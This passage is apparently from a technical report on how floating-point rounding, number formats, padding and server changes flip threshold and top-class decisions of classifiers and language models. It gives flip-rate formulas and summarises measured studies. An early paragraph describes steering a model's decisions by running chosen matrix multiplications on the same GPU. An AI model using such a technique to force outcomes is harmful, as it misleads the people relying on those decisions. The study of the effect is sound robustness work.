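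The first test simulated different orders of addition. On the boundary, the computed sums ranged from about −3 × 10^(−9) to 3 × 10^(−9). Flips became rarer as the inputs moved away from the boundary and stopped at step 2,400, a distance of 2.4 × 10^(−9). The second test repeated the same calculation 1,000 times on a GPU, where the hardware set the order of addition. The sums stayed within about 0.9 × 10^(−9) of zero, and the flips stopped at step 700.

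Between steps 700 and 2,400, a thousand real runs showed no flips, even though some simulated orders of addition still flipped the decision. A long series of identical results is therefore weak evidence that a case is safe. Flips beyond step 700 can also happen on a real GPU. Running matrix multiplications of a carefully chosen size on the same GPU changed the order of the additions and pushed at least 82.7% of the runs towards the decision the team wanted. This method worked until step 2,400.

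The pattern fits the margin condition, but the distances are unexpectedly large. The team reports using 64-bit numbers, and with inputs of around 1, the limit for a sum of this kind is about 10^(−13), more than 10,000 times smaller than the reported spread. Either the inputs were much larger or some part of the calculation was less precise. The team saw similar behaviour in fp16 and fp32, with flips at larger distances.

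### Relative error near the threshold

Comparing a score s with a threshold t means checking the sign of s − t. Suppose the exact score is 0.8001, the computed score is 0.8002 and the threshold is 0.8. The computed score is off by about 0.01%, but its distance from the threshold is 0.0002 instead of 0.0001, an error of 100%.

The relative error of s − t can be as large as e / |s − t|. If e is 0.0001, this bound is 0.1% for a margin of 0.1, 10% for a margin of 0.001 and 1,000% for a margin of 0.00001. The bound grows without limit as s approaches t. The computed difference can have the wrong sign only if its relative error is more than 100%, which is the margin condition expressed in terms of relative error.

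Subtracting the threshold from the score adds no rounding error when both are positive floating-point numbers of the same format and differ by no more than a factor of two. But the leading digits they share cancel out, leaving only the last digits, which contain the earlier rounding errors. A score that is correct to seven digits can therefore have a margin with no correct digits.

### Why extra digits do not remove the problem

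Each additional significant bit roughly halves e, and with it the width of the zone around the threshold where a decision can flip. Going from bf16 to fp32 adds 16 bits, which makes the zone about 65,000 times narrower. But the zone still has some width as long as the computer rounds, and the extra precision doesn't protect a score that falls inside it.

A program could try to avoid this problem by computing the score s with more and more digits until the error limit is smaller than the distance from the threshold t. If s and t differ, the program eventually stops with the right answer, but if they are equal, it never stops, because the next digit might still differ however many have matched.

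For arbitrary real numbers, no method can always decide whether a score is above a threshold. Mathematicians call a number computable if some program can calculate it to any requested accuracy. For any program P, let x be the number whose k-th binary digit is 1 if P stops at exactly step k, and 0 otherwise. This number is computable, because running P for k steps gives its first k digits, and it equals 0 exactly when P never stops. A method that could decide whether any computable number equals 0 could therefore also determine whether any program ever stops. No such method exists, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. The same argument rules out a general test for whether a score of t + x is greater than a threshold t.

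This problem does not fully arise for most classifiers. A linear classifier, for example, only multiplies and adds stored binary numbers, so its exact score has a finite number of digits. A program can calculate all of them and compare the score exactly with a stored threshold, though this takes more time and memory than approximate arithmetic.

### Grids and ties

Finely graded scores rarely equal the threshold exactly, but scores in coarse formats often do. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 1/256 apart. A threshold of 0.99 lies between 253/256 (about 0.9883) and 254/256 (about 0.9922), so bf16 cannot represent it exactly. All exact scores between about 0.9863 and 0.9902 round to 253/256. The filter removes messages with these scores only if the program also rounds the threshold to bf16 and tests for "at least" rather than "greater than".

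| Test | Threshold used | Decision at 253/256 | Filter removes exact scores above about |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least | 0.99 | Deliver | 0.9902 |
| At least | 253/256 | Remove | 0.9863 |
| Greater than | 0.99 | Deliver | 0.9902 |
| Greater than | 253/256 | Deliver | 0.9902 |

Suppose 40 out of 10,000 messages have a bf16 score of 253/256, and the test is whether a score is at least the threshold. If a software update starts rounding the threshold down to that value, all 40 decisions flip together, even though no score has changed. By contrast, differences in the order of additions affect each message separately.

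With finely graded scores, the choice between "at least" and "greater than" hardly matters, because almost no score equals the threshold exactly. In bf16, "greater than 253/256" means the same as "at least 254/256", so the choice moves the effective threshold by a full step. If the program keeps the threshold unrounded, raising it from 0.989 to 0.992 changes no decision, because no bf16 number lies between them, but raising it to 0.993 moves every message with a score of 254/256 into the inbox.

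Rounding can also affect highest-score decisions by making two different logits equal, as with the earlier values of 8.01 and 8.02. If the software always breaks ties by choosing the class listed first, every error caused by such a tie favours the class nearer the top of the list. Errors from earlier steps of the calculation can even reverse the order of two logits, which rounding each exact logit once cannot do. The section on quantization covers how often exact ties occur in language models.

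### Unstable tests in ordinary programs

Researchers who check safety-critical software have studied this problem independently of machine learning. They call a test in a program unstable if, for some input, rounding gives it a different outcome from exact arithmetic. Titolo, Muñoz and colleagues (2018) write in *Eliminating Unstable Tests in Floating-Point Programs* that such tests are an inherent feature of floating-point programs and that programmers generally cannot avoid them completely.

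Their remedy replaces a test such as "is the value greater than 0?" with two stricter ones. The program takes the first branch if the computed value is greater than e, and the second if it is at most −e. In between, it returns a warning because the correct branch is uncertain. The team used a computer-checked proof to show that the new program either follows the same path as exact arithmetic or returns a warning.

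One example comes from software that helps two aircraft on conflicting courses choose compatible directions for avoiding each other. The original function returns 1, −1 or 0, depending on whether an expression is positive, negative or zero. For inputs between −100 and 100, an analysis tool calculated a limit of about 6.5 × 10^(−12) on the error in that expression. When the computed value is near zero, the revised function returns a warning instead of 0, because the exact value may not be zero.

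A second example is a NASA program that checks whether a drone is inside a permitted area. For each edge of the area, the program determines the direction from the drone to each end. A corner almost due north of the drone can therefore cause an error even if the drone is far from the border. Decision trees have a similar weakness, since an input can be close to an inner split point even if the final prediction looks clear.

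The original and revised programs gave the same results for random positions in and around the area. For positions very close to the border, the revised program always returned a warning. As the distance to the border shrank, the share of false warnings, where the original program would have been right, approached 50%, roughly as expected if rounding were equally likely to push the value either way.

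The method needs a reliable error limit for every test. Titolo, Moscato and Muñoz (2020), in *Automatic generation and verification of test-stable floating-point code*, calculate these limits step by step. For example, if two numbers have errors of at most e₁ and e₂, their computed sum has an error of at most e₁ + e₂ plus half the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers of that size. The paper's tools turn a formula written for exact arithmetic into a program that stops with a warning whenever a test may be unstable.

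Some unstable tests are harmless. A program that computes the absolute value of x returns −x if x is negative and x otherwise. If it takes the wrong branch for x = 0.000001, it returns −0.000001, which is almost correct. *A Case Study on Numerical Analysis of a Path Computation Algorithm* (2024) reports a larger example. In one test, a whole-number variable was 100 in floating-point arithmetic but 99 in exact arithmetic, so the program took a different branch. The resulting paths both had 320 points, and their costs had a relative error of only about 7 × 10^(−16). The analysis encountered 351,296 unstable branches along one route through the program.

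When rounding changes which branch a program takes, the size of the error depends on how far apart the results of the two branches are. *Satire* (2025) presents a tool that finds the zone around each branch condition where rounding can change the outcome and calculates the largest difference between the two branches inside that zone. The evaluation ran 10 million tests on each sample program, and for some programs none of these tests hit an unstable case. In a threshold classifier, the two branches are the two possible decisions, so the difference is always as large as it can be.

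### Comparing encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption allows a server to compute with encrypted data without decrypting it. A hospital could send encrypted patient data to an outside classifier and receive an encrypted result. The server cannot read the score, so it cannot directly check whether the score exceeds a threshold. Many such encryption schemes support little beyond addition and multiplication, so the server has to replace the threshold's step function with a polynomial.

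A polynomial has no jumps, so it can only approximate a step. *Conditionals in Homomorphic Encryption and Machine Learning Applications* (2018) points out that the Weierstrass theorem guarantees polynomial approximations of any desired accuracy only for continuous functions. Even high-degree polynomials fit the step poorly near the jump, and they require many multiplications in a row, which homomorphic encryption schemes handle badly.

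*Numerical Method for Comparison on Homomorphically Encrypted Numbers* (Cheon, Kim and colleagues, 2019) compares two positive numbers a and b by approximating aᵏ / (aᵏ + bᵏ) for a large k. As k grows, the result approaches 1 if a is larger and 0 if b is larger, and it stays at 0.5 if they are equal. For a = 1.01 and b = 1, the result is about 0.73 with k = 100 and 0.99995 with k = 1,000. The divisions make the method slow.

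*Efficient Homomorphic Comparison Methods with Optimal Complexity* (Cheon, Kim and Kim) avoids division by applying a polynomial repeatedly. One of its polynomials is f(x) = x(3 − x²) / 2, where x is the score minus the threshold, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Each application moves positive values towards 1 and negative values towards −1. The last column of the table converts the result to a scale from 0 ("below") to 1 ("above").

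| Score minus threshold | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.051 | 0.252 | 0.626 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.026 | 0.513 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

An ordinary comparison always gives a definite answer, even if it is wrong, but the encrypted comparison can return 0.513. The server cannot decrypt this number and keeps calculating with it.

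More rounds narrow the unreliable zone but never remove it. A polynomial has almost the same value just below and just above the threshold, while the correct answers are −1 and 1, so it must be wrong by about 1 or more on at least one side. The accuracy guarantee of Cheon, Kim and Kim therefore excludes pairs of numbers that are closer together than a chosen distance ε. The number of multiplications grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so narrowing the zone adds fairly few multiplications. In their tests, comparing two 16-bit numbers took 1.22 milliseconds on average when the computer processed many pairs together, 18 times faster than the earlier method.

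Later work still excludes values near zero. *Encrypted Fixed-Point Multiplication in Quasilinear Complexity* (2026) uses the same approach and guarantees the sign only for values with magnitude between 1/2 and 3/2. *SoK* (2025), a survey of homomorphic encryption for AI, describes the inaccuracy around zero as a serious limitation in fields such as genomics and finance. Some schemes avoid this inaccuracy by computing exactly with whole numbers, but the degree of the polynomial they need for a comparison can grow exponentially with the number of bits. A faster alternative relies on a special encoding of numbers that does not combine easily with the rest of the calculation.

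## Estimating how many decisions will change

An operator can estimate the flip rate before observing any flips. The estimate requires the share of cases that score close to the threshold and the average distance that scores move between the two computations.

### The flip-rate formula

Suppose a spam filter has a threshold of 0.8, and a second machine computes every score 0.002 higher than the first. Messages that scored from 0.798 up to 0.8 on the first machine will flip. If the second machine's scores are 0.002 lower instead, messages from 0.8 up to 0.802 will flip. Either way, the messages that flip have scores in a range next to the threshold, and that range is as wide as the difference between the two machines' scores.

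Let f(t) be the density of scores at the threshold t, meaning the share of cases per unit of score. With a density of 0.5, a strip 0.01 wide holds about 0.5% of all messages. Real numerical differences vary from message to message, so the width of the strip varies too. Averaging over all widths gives

flip rate ≈ f(t) × E|d|,

where d is the numerical difference and E|d| is its average size, ignoring the sign.

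If the differences follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, then E|d| is √(2/π) × s, or about 0.8s. With a density of 0.5 and s = 0.002, the flip rate is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.002 = 0.0008, or 0.08%. For a filter that handles ten million messages, about 8,000 decisions would change. With s = 0.000001, about 4 would change.

The factor 0.8 assumes that the differences follow a bell curve. If 99 scores out of 100 are identical on both machines and the other differs by 0.02, the standard deviation is still 0.002, but the average absolute difference, E|d|, is only 0.0002. The flip rate is then 0.01% instead of 0.08%. Measuring E|d| directly is therefore safer than calculating it from the standard deviation.

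The formula assumes that d is small enough for the density to be nearly constant over the distance a score can move, and that d does not depend on the score near the threshold. Over the whole range of scores, d often does depend on the score. Kasa and colleagues saw the largest change in probability in bf16 among the texts with the widest margins, none of which changed label. Including such cases in the average would overstate the flip rate.

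### The formula for the two leading classes

For classifiers that pick the highest logit, Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derives a similar formula:

flip rate ≈ ρ(0) × E|Δg| / 2.

Here ρ(0) is the density of margins at zero, and Δg is the change in the gap between the two largest logits. The formula divides by two because only a narrowing gap can cause a flip, and it assumes that gaps narrow as often as they widen.

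The two formulas agree. In a two-class spam filter, the score can be defined as the spam logit minus the other logit, with a threshold of 0. The margin is the absolute value of the score, so scores of 0.01 and −0.01 both have a margin of 0.01, and the density of margins at zero is twice the density of scores there. If the density of scores at zero is 0.5, the density of margins is 1. With E|Δg| = 0.0016, the flip rate is then 1 × 0.0016 / 2 = 0.0008, as before.

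With three or more classes, a third class can overtake the top two, a case the formula omits. This requires three logits to be close together, so it becomes rare when the numerical differences are very small.

### Random differences and constant shifts

Many classifiers flag only a small share of cases. Suppose a fraud detector checks ten million payments and flags the 1% with the highest scores, and the density at its threshold is 0.05. With s = 0.002, the flip rate is 0.05 × 0.0016 = 0.008%, or 800 payments. If the differences are as often positive as negative, about 400 of the 100,000 flagged payments (0.4%) lose their flag and about 400 others gain one.

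If the differences are independent, the total number of flags typically changes by only about 28, the square root of 800, because gains and losses nearly cancel. A constant shift of the same average size also flips 800 payments, but all in one direction, so the total changes by 800.

| Change in the scores | Flags lost | Flags gained | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, s = 0.002 | about 400 | about 400 | about 100,000 |
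| Every score rises by 0.0016 | 0 | 800 | 100,800 |
| Every score falls by 0.0016 | 800 | 0 | 99,200 |

The net change in the share of flagged cases is about f(t) × E(d), where E(d) is the signed average difference. Random differences cancel out in this average but a constant shift does not, so counting flagged cases can reveal a shift but not random flips.

A constant shift has the same effect as moving the threshold in the opposite direction. If every score rises by 0.0016, a threshold of 0.8 selects the same cases that a threshold of 0.7984 selected before. The operator can undo this shift by raising the threshold to 0.8016, but no change to the threshold can undo random differences.

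Cutting off digits, as the Vancouver Stock Exchange did, shifts values in one direction, while rounding to the nearest number usually has no preferred direction. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, compared the internal values of language models at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16. If larger batches had pushed the values steadily in one direction, the distance between batch sizes 4 and 16 would have been the sum of the other two distances. In all 224 comparisons in 16-bit formats, the three distances were about equal, which rules out a steady drift, though each batch size could still have a fixed offset.

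Differences can look random across messages even when each one is repeatable. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026) splits the error in each logit into a fixed part and a part that varies from run to run. With ordinary rounding to the nearest number, the part that varies is zero, so repeating the same two computations would flip the same messages. The formula still applies because it averages over messages rather than over runs.

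### Threshold placement, number of classes and calibration

The fraud detector flips a tenth as many decisions as the spam filter because fewer scores lie near its threshold. But it loses 0.4% of its flags, which is a larger share than the spam filter loses. If the spam filter removes 30% of messages, the 0.04% of messages that it newly delivers are only about 0.13% of its removals.

Kasa and colleagues show that the number of changed decisions depends on the position of the threshold. They converted classifiers from fp32 to bf16 and compared 799,620 pairs of results. The most likely class changed in 0.991% of pairs, but decisions based on thresholds fitted to each class changed in 3.077%. Part of the increase may come from having several thresholds per text, since each one gives the result another chance to change.

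The team also listed the 1% of texts with the highest scores for each class. The conversion replaced 12.7% of the texts on these lists, or about one in eight. This is a small share of all texts, with about 0.13% dropping out and as many joining, but it matters to anyone who acts only on the listed texts.

The formula does not include the number of classes, but having more classes tends to bring the scores of the top two closer together, which raises the density of margins at zero. When Kasa and colleagues changed the batch size of a generative classifier running in bf16, 2 of 64 labels changed with two classes and 4 or 5 of 64 changed with five, although the logits moved only about half as far with five classes. These counts are too small to rule out chance.

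Khatri found a much larger contrast. In bf16, changing the batch size flipped 0.14% of the decisions of activation probes, small two-class classifiers that take a language model's internal values as input. It also changed 2.1% of the model's next-token choices, from a vocabulary of about 100,000. The probes and the language model also learned different tasks, so the number of classes may not explain the whole gap.

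Calibration adjusts scores to match actual frequencies, for example so that 80% of the messages with a score of 0.8 are spam. A common method, temperature scaling, divides all logits by the same constant. As Felicio points out, this leaves every highest-logit decision unchanged, so the same decisions flip. Dividing by 2 halves the numerical differences, but it also halves the margins, which doubles their density at zero.

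How rescaling the logits affects the flip rate depends on whether the operator also moves the threshold. In a two-class spam filter, dividing the logits by 2 turns a spam probability of 0.8 into 0.667. If the operator moves the threshold from 0.8 to 0.667, the same messages remain borderline and the flip rate stays the same. If the threshold stays at 0.8, the borderline messages are those that used to score about 0.94, and the density of messages around that score may be quite different.

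Higher confidence often goes with fewer flips because fewer cases have small margins. Across three model sizes, Kasa and colleagues found that the average probability of the predicted class rose from 55% to 85%, while the share of labels that changed with the number format fell from 3.7% to 0.6%. Probabilities moved 1.2 percentage points more on average, but the drop in small-margin cases outweighed this. The larger models also differed in training quality, so higher confidence may not be the cause of the fewer flips.

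### Estimating the density and the differences

An operator can estimate f(t) by scoring a held-out sample (cases not used in training) and counting the scores in a window around the threshold. If 1,000 of 100,000 messages score between 0.79 and 0.81, the window holds 1% of the messages and is 0.02 wide, so the estimated density is 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5. A count of 1,000 gives this estimate a typical sampling error of about 3%.

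A narrower window contains fewer messages, so the estimate is less certain. A very wide window includes scores where the density differs from that near the threshold. The sample should also resemble the real traffic. Training data would usually give too low a density, because training tends to push scores away from the threshold. A test set with equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages could give a density that is too high or too low.

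When the classifier picks the class with the highest logit, the margin is the gap between the two leading logits. This gap cannot be negative, so the window starts at zero. If 2,000 of 100,000 texts have a gap of less than 0.02, the density of margins near zero is 0.02 (the fraction of texts) / 0.02 (the width of the window) = 1.

Counting values in a narrow window can give a wrong density estimate when the number format is coarse. For example, no bf16 number lies between 0.797 and 0.8005, so a window with these limits would be empty and the estimated density would be zero. Felicio ran into this problem with margins in bf16. The estimated density at zero was negative, which is impossible, for 50 of 54 combinations of model and text collection. Felicio therefore computed the final logits in fp32 for all analyses of margins. Exact ties need to be counted separately.

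To estimate E|d|, the operator runs the same cases under both serving conditions and averages the absolute differences, preferably using only cases near the threshold. In the token-probability measurements described earlier, for example, probabilities near 0 or 1 varied much less than those in the middle, so an average over all cases would be too low for a threshold of 0.5.

When flips are rare, this method needs far less data than counting them. If 4 in 10 million decisions flip, an operator would need to compare about 2.5 million cases to expect one flip. A few thousand cases are often enough to estimate the density and the average difference.

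### What zero observed flips prove

Suppose a test compares n cases and finds no flips. If the true flip rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. This probability falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3. The 95% upper confidence limit for the flip rate is therefore about 3/n.

After 10,000 cases without a flip, the limit is 0.03%, which would still allow 3,000 flips among ten million messages. Showing this way that the rate is at most 4 in ten million would take 7.5 million independent cases without a flip.

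Published tests often count the same text many times. Kasa and colleagues found no label changes in 226,104 fp32 comparisons across different batch sizes. If the comparisons were independent, the upper limit on the rate of label changes would be 0.0013%, but many of them share a model or a text.

Khatri reports no flips in 201,960 evaluations of activation probes in fp32. These evaluations cover only 1,870 different texts, each tested 108 times with different models, probes, batch sizes and positions in the text. The upper limit on the flip rate is 0.0015% if all the evaluations are independent, but 0.16% under the more cautious assumption that only the texts are. Under that assumption, the count alone does not show that fp32 is more stable than bf16, for which Khatri measured a flip rate of 0.14%.

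The size of the differences is stronger evidence. In Gemma, changing the batch size moved the internal values by about 0.5% in bf16 and about 0.00005% in fp32, so the formula predicts about 10,000 times fewer flips in fp32. In the other two models, at least 99.9% of the sets of internal values at the end of the prompt were bit-for-bit identical across batch sizes in fp32. Identical values cannot cause a flip, so these cases don't show what would happen on hardware where the values differ.

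A result of zero also applies only to the type of decision tested. When Kasa and colleagues compared batch sizes of 32 and 8, none of 799,620 labels changed, but about three of the threshold decisions (0.0004%) did.

### Correlated errors

Errors in the logits of one case can be correlated. If both leading logits rise by 0.01, the gap between them stays the same. When each error has standard deviation s and the correlation is r, the standard deviation of the change in the gap is s × √(2(1 − r)). This is 1.41s for uncorrelated errors and 0.45s for a correlation of 0.9, which would cut the flip rate by about two thirds. Measuring the change in the gap directly accounts for any correlation.

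Correlation between cases does not change the expected number of flips, but it makes the actual number less predictable. If a newsletter goes to 5,000 subscribers and the filter processes every copy under the same conditions, either all 5,000 decisions flip or none do.

Many analyses assume independent errors because this simplifies the mathematics. Whenever it uses a probabilistic model, *TAO* (2025), a paper on verifying neural-network computations, assumes that rounding errors are independent and average zero.

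Yashwanth (2025), in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, disputes the assumption that floating-point errors are independent. He ran 10,000 trials with random matrices, treated the 1,024 outputs as logits, and compared each result computed alone with the same result from a batch of 16. He calculated that independent Gaussian errors of the measured size would flip 1.36% of decisions in bf16 and 0.17% in fp16, but no decision flipped in either format. He concludes that the errors are correlated in a way that keeps decisions from changing.

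The 3/n limit for 10,000 trials is 0.03%, so both predictions were clearly too high. But the study gives little reason to blame correlation. The measured standard deviation was 2.2 times as large in bf16 as in fp16, so the linear formula would give a flip rate about 2.2 times as large, yet the predicted rate was 8 times as large. The study also warrants caution in general because two of its four references contain placeholders instead of identification numbers.

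The gaps between neighbouring numbers in the two formats differ by a factor of eight, which suggests that exact ties inflated the predictions. Yashwanth's calculation gives a tie a 50% chance of flipping. But if both computations produce the same tie, software that always takes the class listed first picks the same class both times.

The direct evidence for correlation is also weak. Yashwanth estimated the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together, for every pair of outputs. Pairs of different outputs contributed 9% of the total in bf16 and 47% in fp16, and Yashwanth takes any share above zero as a sign of correlation. But with 10,000 trials, each of the roughly one million pairs would have a small estimated covariance by chance alone. For independent Gaussian errors, these would add up to about 89% of the total, more than the study found. The shares could be lower if most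 outputs were identical in both computations. The errors would then not follow a bell curve, but they could still be independent.

Trained models provide better evidence for the formula. In Khatri's tests, changing the batch size moved the internal values of two models almost 8 times as far in bf16 as in fp16. The probes' flip rates were 0.14% in bf16 and 0.018% in fp16, a ratio of about 8, as the formula predicts. But the fp16 rate comes from only about six flips, so the true ratio could easily be 4 or 16. For compressed language models, where the errors are larger, Felicio found typical flip rates 0.93 to 1.09 times what the two-class formula predicts, depending on the text collection.

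## Measured changes when the same model is served differently

The flip-rate formula predicts very few flips in fp32 and noticeably more in bf16. In the broadest test for text classifiers, Kasa and colleagues trained 180 of them and then changed one serving condition at a time, keeping the weights and texts fixed.

The 180 classifiers cover every combination of four designs, three sizes, five public datasets and three random starting points. The datasets contain film reviews, news articles and texts labelled by emotion. Two designs use BERT, a language model that reads the whole text at once. One is the standard version, which computes one logit per class, and the other fills in a blank where the label should be. The other two designs use GPT-2, which reads from left to right. One predicts the label as the next word after the text, and the other, the generative classifier described earlier,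 computes how probable the text is under each label.

The team kept only the 158 classifiers whose accuracy was more than 1.15 times that of guessing, because a classifier that always gives the same answer never flips. The largest have 12 layers, which is small by current standards.

### Batch size and number format

In fp32, changing the batch size flipped none of 226,104 decisions. Compiling the model or moving it to another program for running models shifted logits by at most 0.00003 and flipped none of 64 decisions. Zero flips in 64 decisions is consistent with a flip rate of almost 5%, but shifts this small can flip a decision only when the logits are almost exactly tied.

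In bf16, changing the batch size flipped some decisions, mostly where the top two classes were almost tied. When the gap between the top two logits was below 0.01, 30.6% of labels changed. With two classes, a gap of 0.01 corresponds to probabilities of about 50.2% and 49.8%. When the gap was 0.25 or more, which gives the leading class a probability of at least 56% in the two-class case, only 0.18% of labels changed.

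Cases with wide margins are so common that they can still contribute many of the flips. If 1% of texts had a gap below 0.01 and 95% had a gap of at least 0.25, the first group would add 0.31 percentage points to the flip rate and the second would add 0.17.

Kasa and colleagues write that no label changed in the group with the widest margins, where the shift of 56.7 percentage points occurred. This conflicts with the 0.18% rate they report, unless they mean a different grouping.

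Converting a model to a lower-precision format affects some classifiers much more than others. Moving from fp32 to bf16 flipped none of 192 decisions by standard BERT classifiers and 2 of 192 by generative ones. Moving to fp16 flipped none in either group. The largest logit change for BERT was 0.028 in bf16 and 0.0031 in fp16. For the generative classifiers it was 0.56 and 0.064. In both groups the bf16 change was about nine times the fp16 change, close to the factor of eight between the two formats' unit roundoffs. The largest changes were about 20 times as big for the generative classifiers as for BERT, probably because generative logits add up a term for every token.

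Changing the format flipped 1.6% of decisions on average across all 158 classifiers. The median was 0.25% and the worst result was 40%, so a few unstable classifiers raise the average considerably. The average weights every comparison equally, which may be why it is higher than the 0.991% reported earlier for individual texts.

### Integer scales and a move to another machine

Integer arithmetic can let other users' texts affect a decision if the software recomputes the scale factor for each batch. Kasa and colleagues measured how often this flips a label by replacing only the other texts in the batch. The generative classifiers changed 8 of 384 labels in batches of 8, 10 in batches of 64 and 14 (3.6%) in batches of 256. A larger batch contains more texts that can alter the scale. BERT changed at most 1 of 192 labels in any test.

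When texts were processed one at a time, switching from a fixed scale to a recomputed one flipped 4 of the generative models' 192 decisions and none of BERT's. All four flips came from the smallest model.

Companies often change several conditions at once, as when they move a classifier from a GPU using fp32 to a cheaper CPU using 8-bit integers. This move changed about 0.3% of labels for the standard BERT classifiers and about 2% for each of the two designs that predict a label word. For the generative classifiers, it changed 5.6% of labels on average and 39% in the worst case. The paper also gives an average of 1.5% for all 158 classifiers, which is lower than the averages by design would imply, so the figures probably cover different selections of models.

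Separate tests suggest that 8-bit integer arithmetic causes most of these changes. Changing only the processor flipped none of 128 decisions for either BERT or the generative design, and moved the generative logits by at most 0.002. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic on the same processor moved those logits by up to 0.28 on the GPU and 0.59 on the ordinary processor.

### Why padding is a different problem

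The largest effect that Kasa and colleagues measured came from changing the padded length of the texts, not from rounding. This changed about 10% of all labels. In the GPT-2 classifiers, about one label in five changed (35,591 of 176,778), while none changed in the same number of comparisons with the BERT classifiers.

In this study, the GPT-2 classifiers had the padding blanks in front of the text. A text of 10 tokens therefore occupies positions 3 to 12 when padded to a length of 12, and positions 91 to 100 when padded to match a 100-token text in the same batch. GPT-2 has learned a separate list of numbers for each position, which it adds to the numbers that represent the token there, so the padded length changes the model's input even though the model ignores the blanks. The BERT classifiers had the blanks at the end, so the text occupies positions 1 to 10 at either length.

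Exact arithmetic would not prevent the changes caused by padding, which can occur even when the margin is wide. Padding flipped 363 of the 120,751 decisions in which the top two logits were at least 4 apart (with two classes, a gap of 4 means 98% against 2%). Changing the number format or moving to the integer processor flipped no decisions in 3.65 million comparisons with margins this wide.

A further experiment confirms that the shifted positions cause the flips. The team trained GPT-2 classifiers that number only the real tokens, starting from zero. Changing the padded length then flipped none of 25,986 decisions. When the team gave the same classifiers the shifted positions, 5,769 decisions (22%) flipped. Padding in front of the text is harmless in a model that uses only the distance between tokens. In Qwen3, a newer language model of this kind, none of 29,463 decisions flipped.

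Padding can look like an effect of batch size, because a server often pads each batch to the length of its longest text. One test compared texts processed alone at a fixed length with texts in large batches padded this way, and about 1.6% of the generative classifiers' labels changed in fp32. Changing the batch size alone had flipped no labels in fp32, so these changes came from padding and should not count as flips from rounding.

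Larger batches can even reduce the effect. Padding texts to the length of the longest in their batch, instead of to a fixed length, changed 19 of 192 labels in batches of 8 but only 3 in batches of 256. A large batch is more likely to include a text near the maximum length, so the two methods pad to similar lengths.

### A larger model in fp32 and bf16

In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) tested Laya, a larger model with 421 million parameters. Laya is a decision model. Given a text, a question and a list of possible answers, it computes the probability of each answer without generating text.

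The study is mainly about compression, but it includes a control with the original fp32 model. The team used 1,494 items written by a language model, such as support tickets and reports of hardware failures, and 800 multiple-choice questions from public benchmarks. They ran all 2,294 items in batches of 1, 4, 16 and 64, and also in reverse order. No decision changed, and the probabilities moved by at most 0.01 percentage points. Moving the fp32 model from a GPU to a CPU changed none of the decisions on the 1,494 model-written items.

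By the 3/n rule, zero flips in 2,294 decisions is consistent with a true flip rate of up to 0.13%. The tiny shifts in probability suggest that the rate is much lower. But every batch-size run used the same GPU and software, so the control cannot rule out larger differences with other GPUs or software.

When the team switched Laya from fp32 to bf16, the flip rate depended strongly on the questions.

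| Questions | Decisions | Flips in bf16 | Median gap between the top two logits | Gap below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kinds as in training | 1,221 | 3 (0.2%) | 5.7 | 4% |
| New kind, with 12 options | 273 | 0 | 4.9 | 7% |
| Public benchmarks | 800 | 18 (2.2%) | 0.7 | 59% |

Laya had not been trained for the benchmark questions and got 37% of them right, so its leading options often had similar scores. An operator who tests only familiar questions could therefore underestimate the flip rate for unfamiliar ones. Fp16 caused 2 flips in total, compared with 21 for bf16.

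### Restarts and changes of server software

In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) tested the server programs that many companies use to run large models, which the two studies above did not. They used two decision models from Cloudflare, Clef-flash with 9 billion parameters and Clef with 27 billion. They ran 2,400 questions, the first 200 from each of 12 public tasks, all on one Nvidia machine.

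The team compared three programs: transformers, vLLM and llama.cpp. They also restarted servers with identical settings. The table shows how many of the 2,400 decisions flipped.

| What changed | Format | Clef-flash | Clef |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp | bf16 | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM | bf16 | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM | 8-bit | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM | 4-bit | 20 | 22 |
| From transformers to llama.cpp | bf16 | 6 | 16 |
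| From transformers to vLLM | bf16 | 8 | 13 |
| Batch size from 1 to 8 | bf16 | 8 | 15 |
| Another kernel for some layers | bf16 | 10 | 14 |

Khan and Tiwari cite this study for the finding that differences in server program, restarts and batches changed up to 0.92% of decisions. In the study itself, that maximum is the 22 decisions that flipped after a restart of the 4-bit version of Clef. The highest rate in bf16 was 0.67%, or 16 flips. Both servers in the restart test used the same 4-bit weights, so the 22 flips don't include the much larger number caused by converting the weights to 4 bits.

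The cause of the restart flips is unclear. Blagojevich and Sunderland suspected that vLLM chose between two sets of kernels when it started. If so, the results after a third start should have matched one of the first two exactly. But on 12% of the questions, the 4-bit model's results differed from both. The third start produced 22 flips compared with the first and only 4 compared with the second, so a single restart can give a misleading estimate of how many flips to expect. vLLM also handled 16 requests at a time, so the batches may have differed between runs. Llama.cpp, which handled one request at a time, gave bit-for-bit identical results after a restart.

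The kernel change in the last row can happen by accident. For some layers, the transformers library uses one of three implementations depending on which packages are installed, and the version in this study did not report which one it used. Installing a package for another purpose could therefore flip about 0.5% of decisions.

Padding may explain part of the batch-size result, because the software padded each text to the length of the longest in its group. Blagojevich and Sunderland consider this plausible but did not test it. They also cite Li and colleagues, who found that raising the number of simultaneous users from 1 to 64 changed up to 3.2% of decisions in vLLM. Their own results come from one machine and two models of the same family, so rates could be higher or lower on other machines or models.

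### Repeated calls to hosted services

Many companies use another company's service to run their requests and cannot see its hardware, software or batches. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested five hosted decision models by sending each the same 50 requests twice. Each request asked which of two answers was better. The test did not use a cache, so stored responses from the first call could not affect the second.

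| Service | Pairs compared | Same choice | Identical probabilities | Average change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 50 | 100% | 36% | 1.4 points | 7.0 points |
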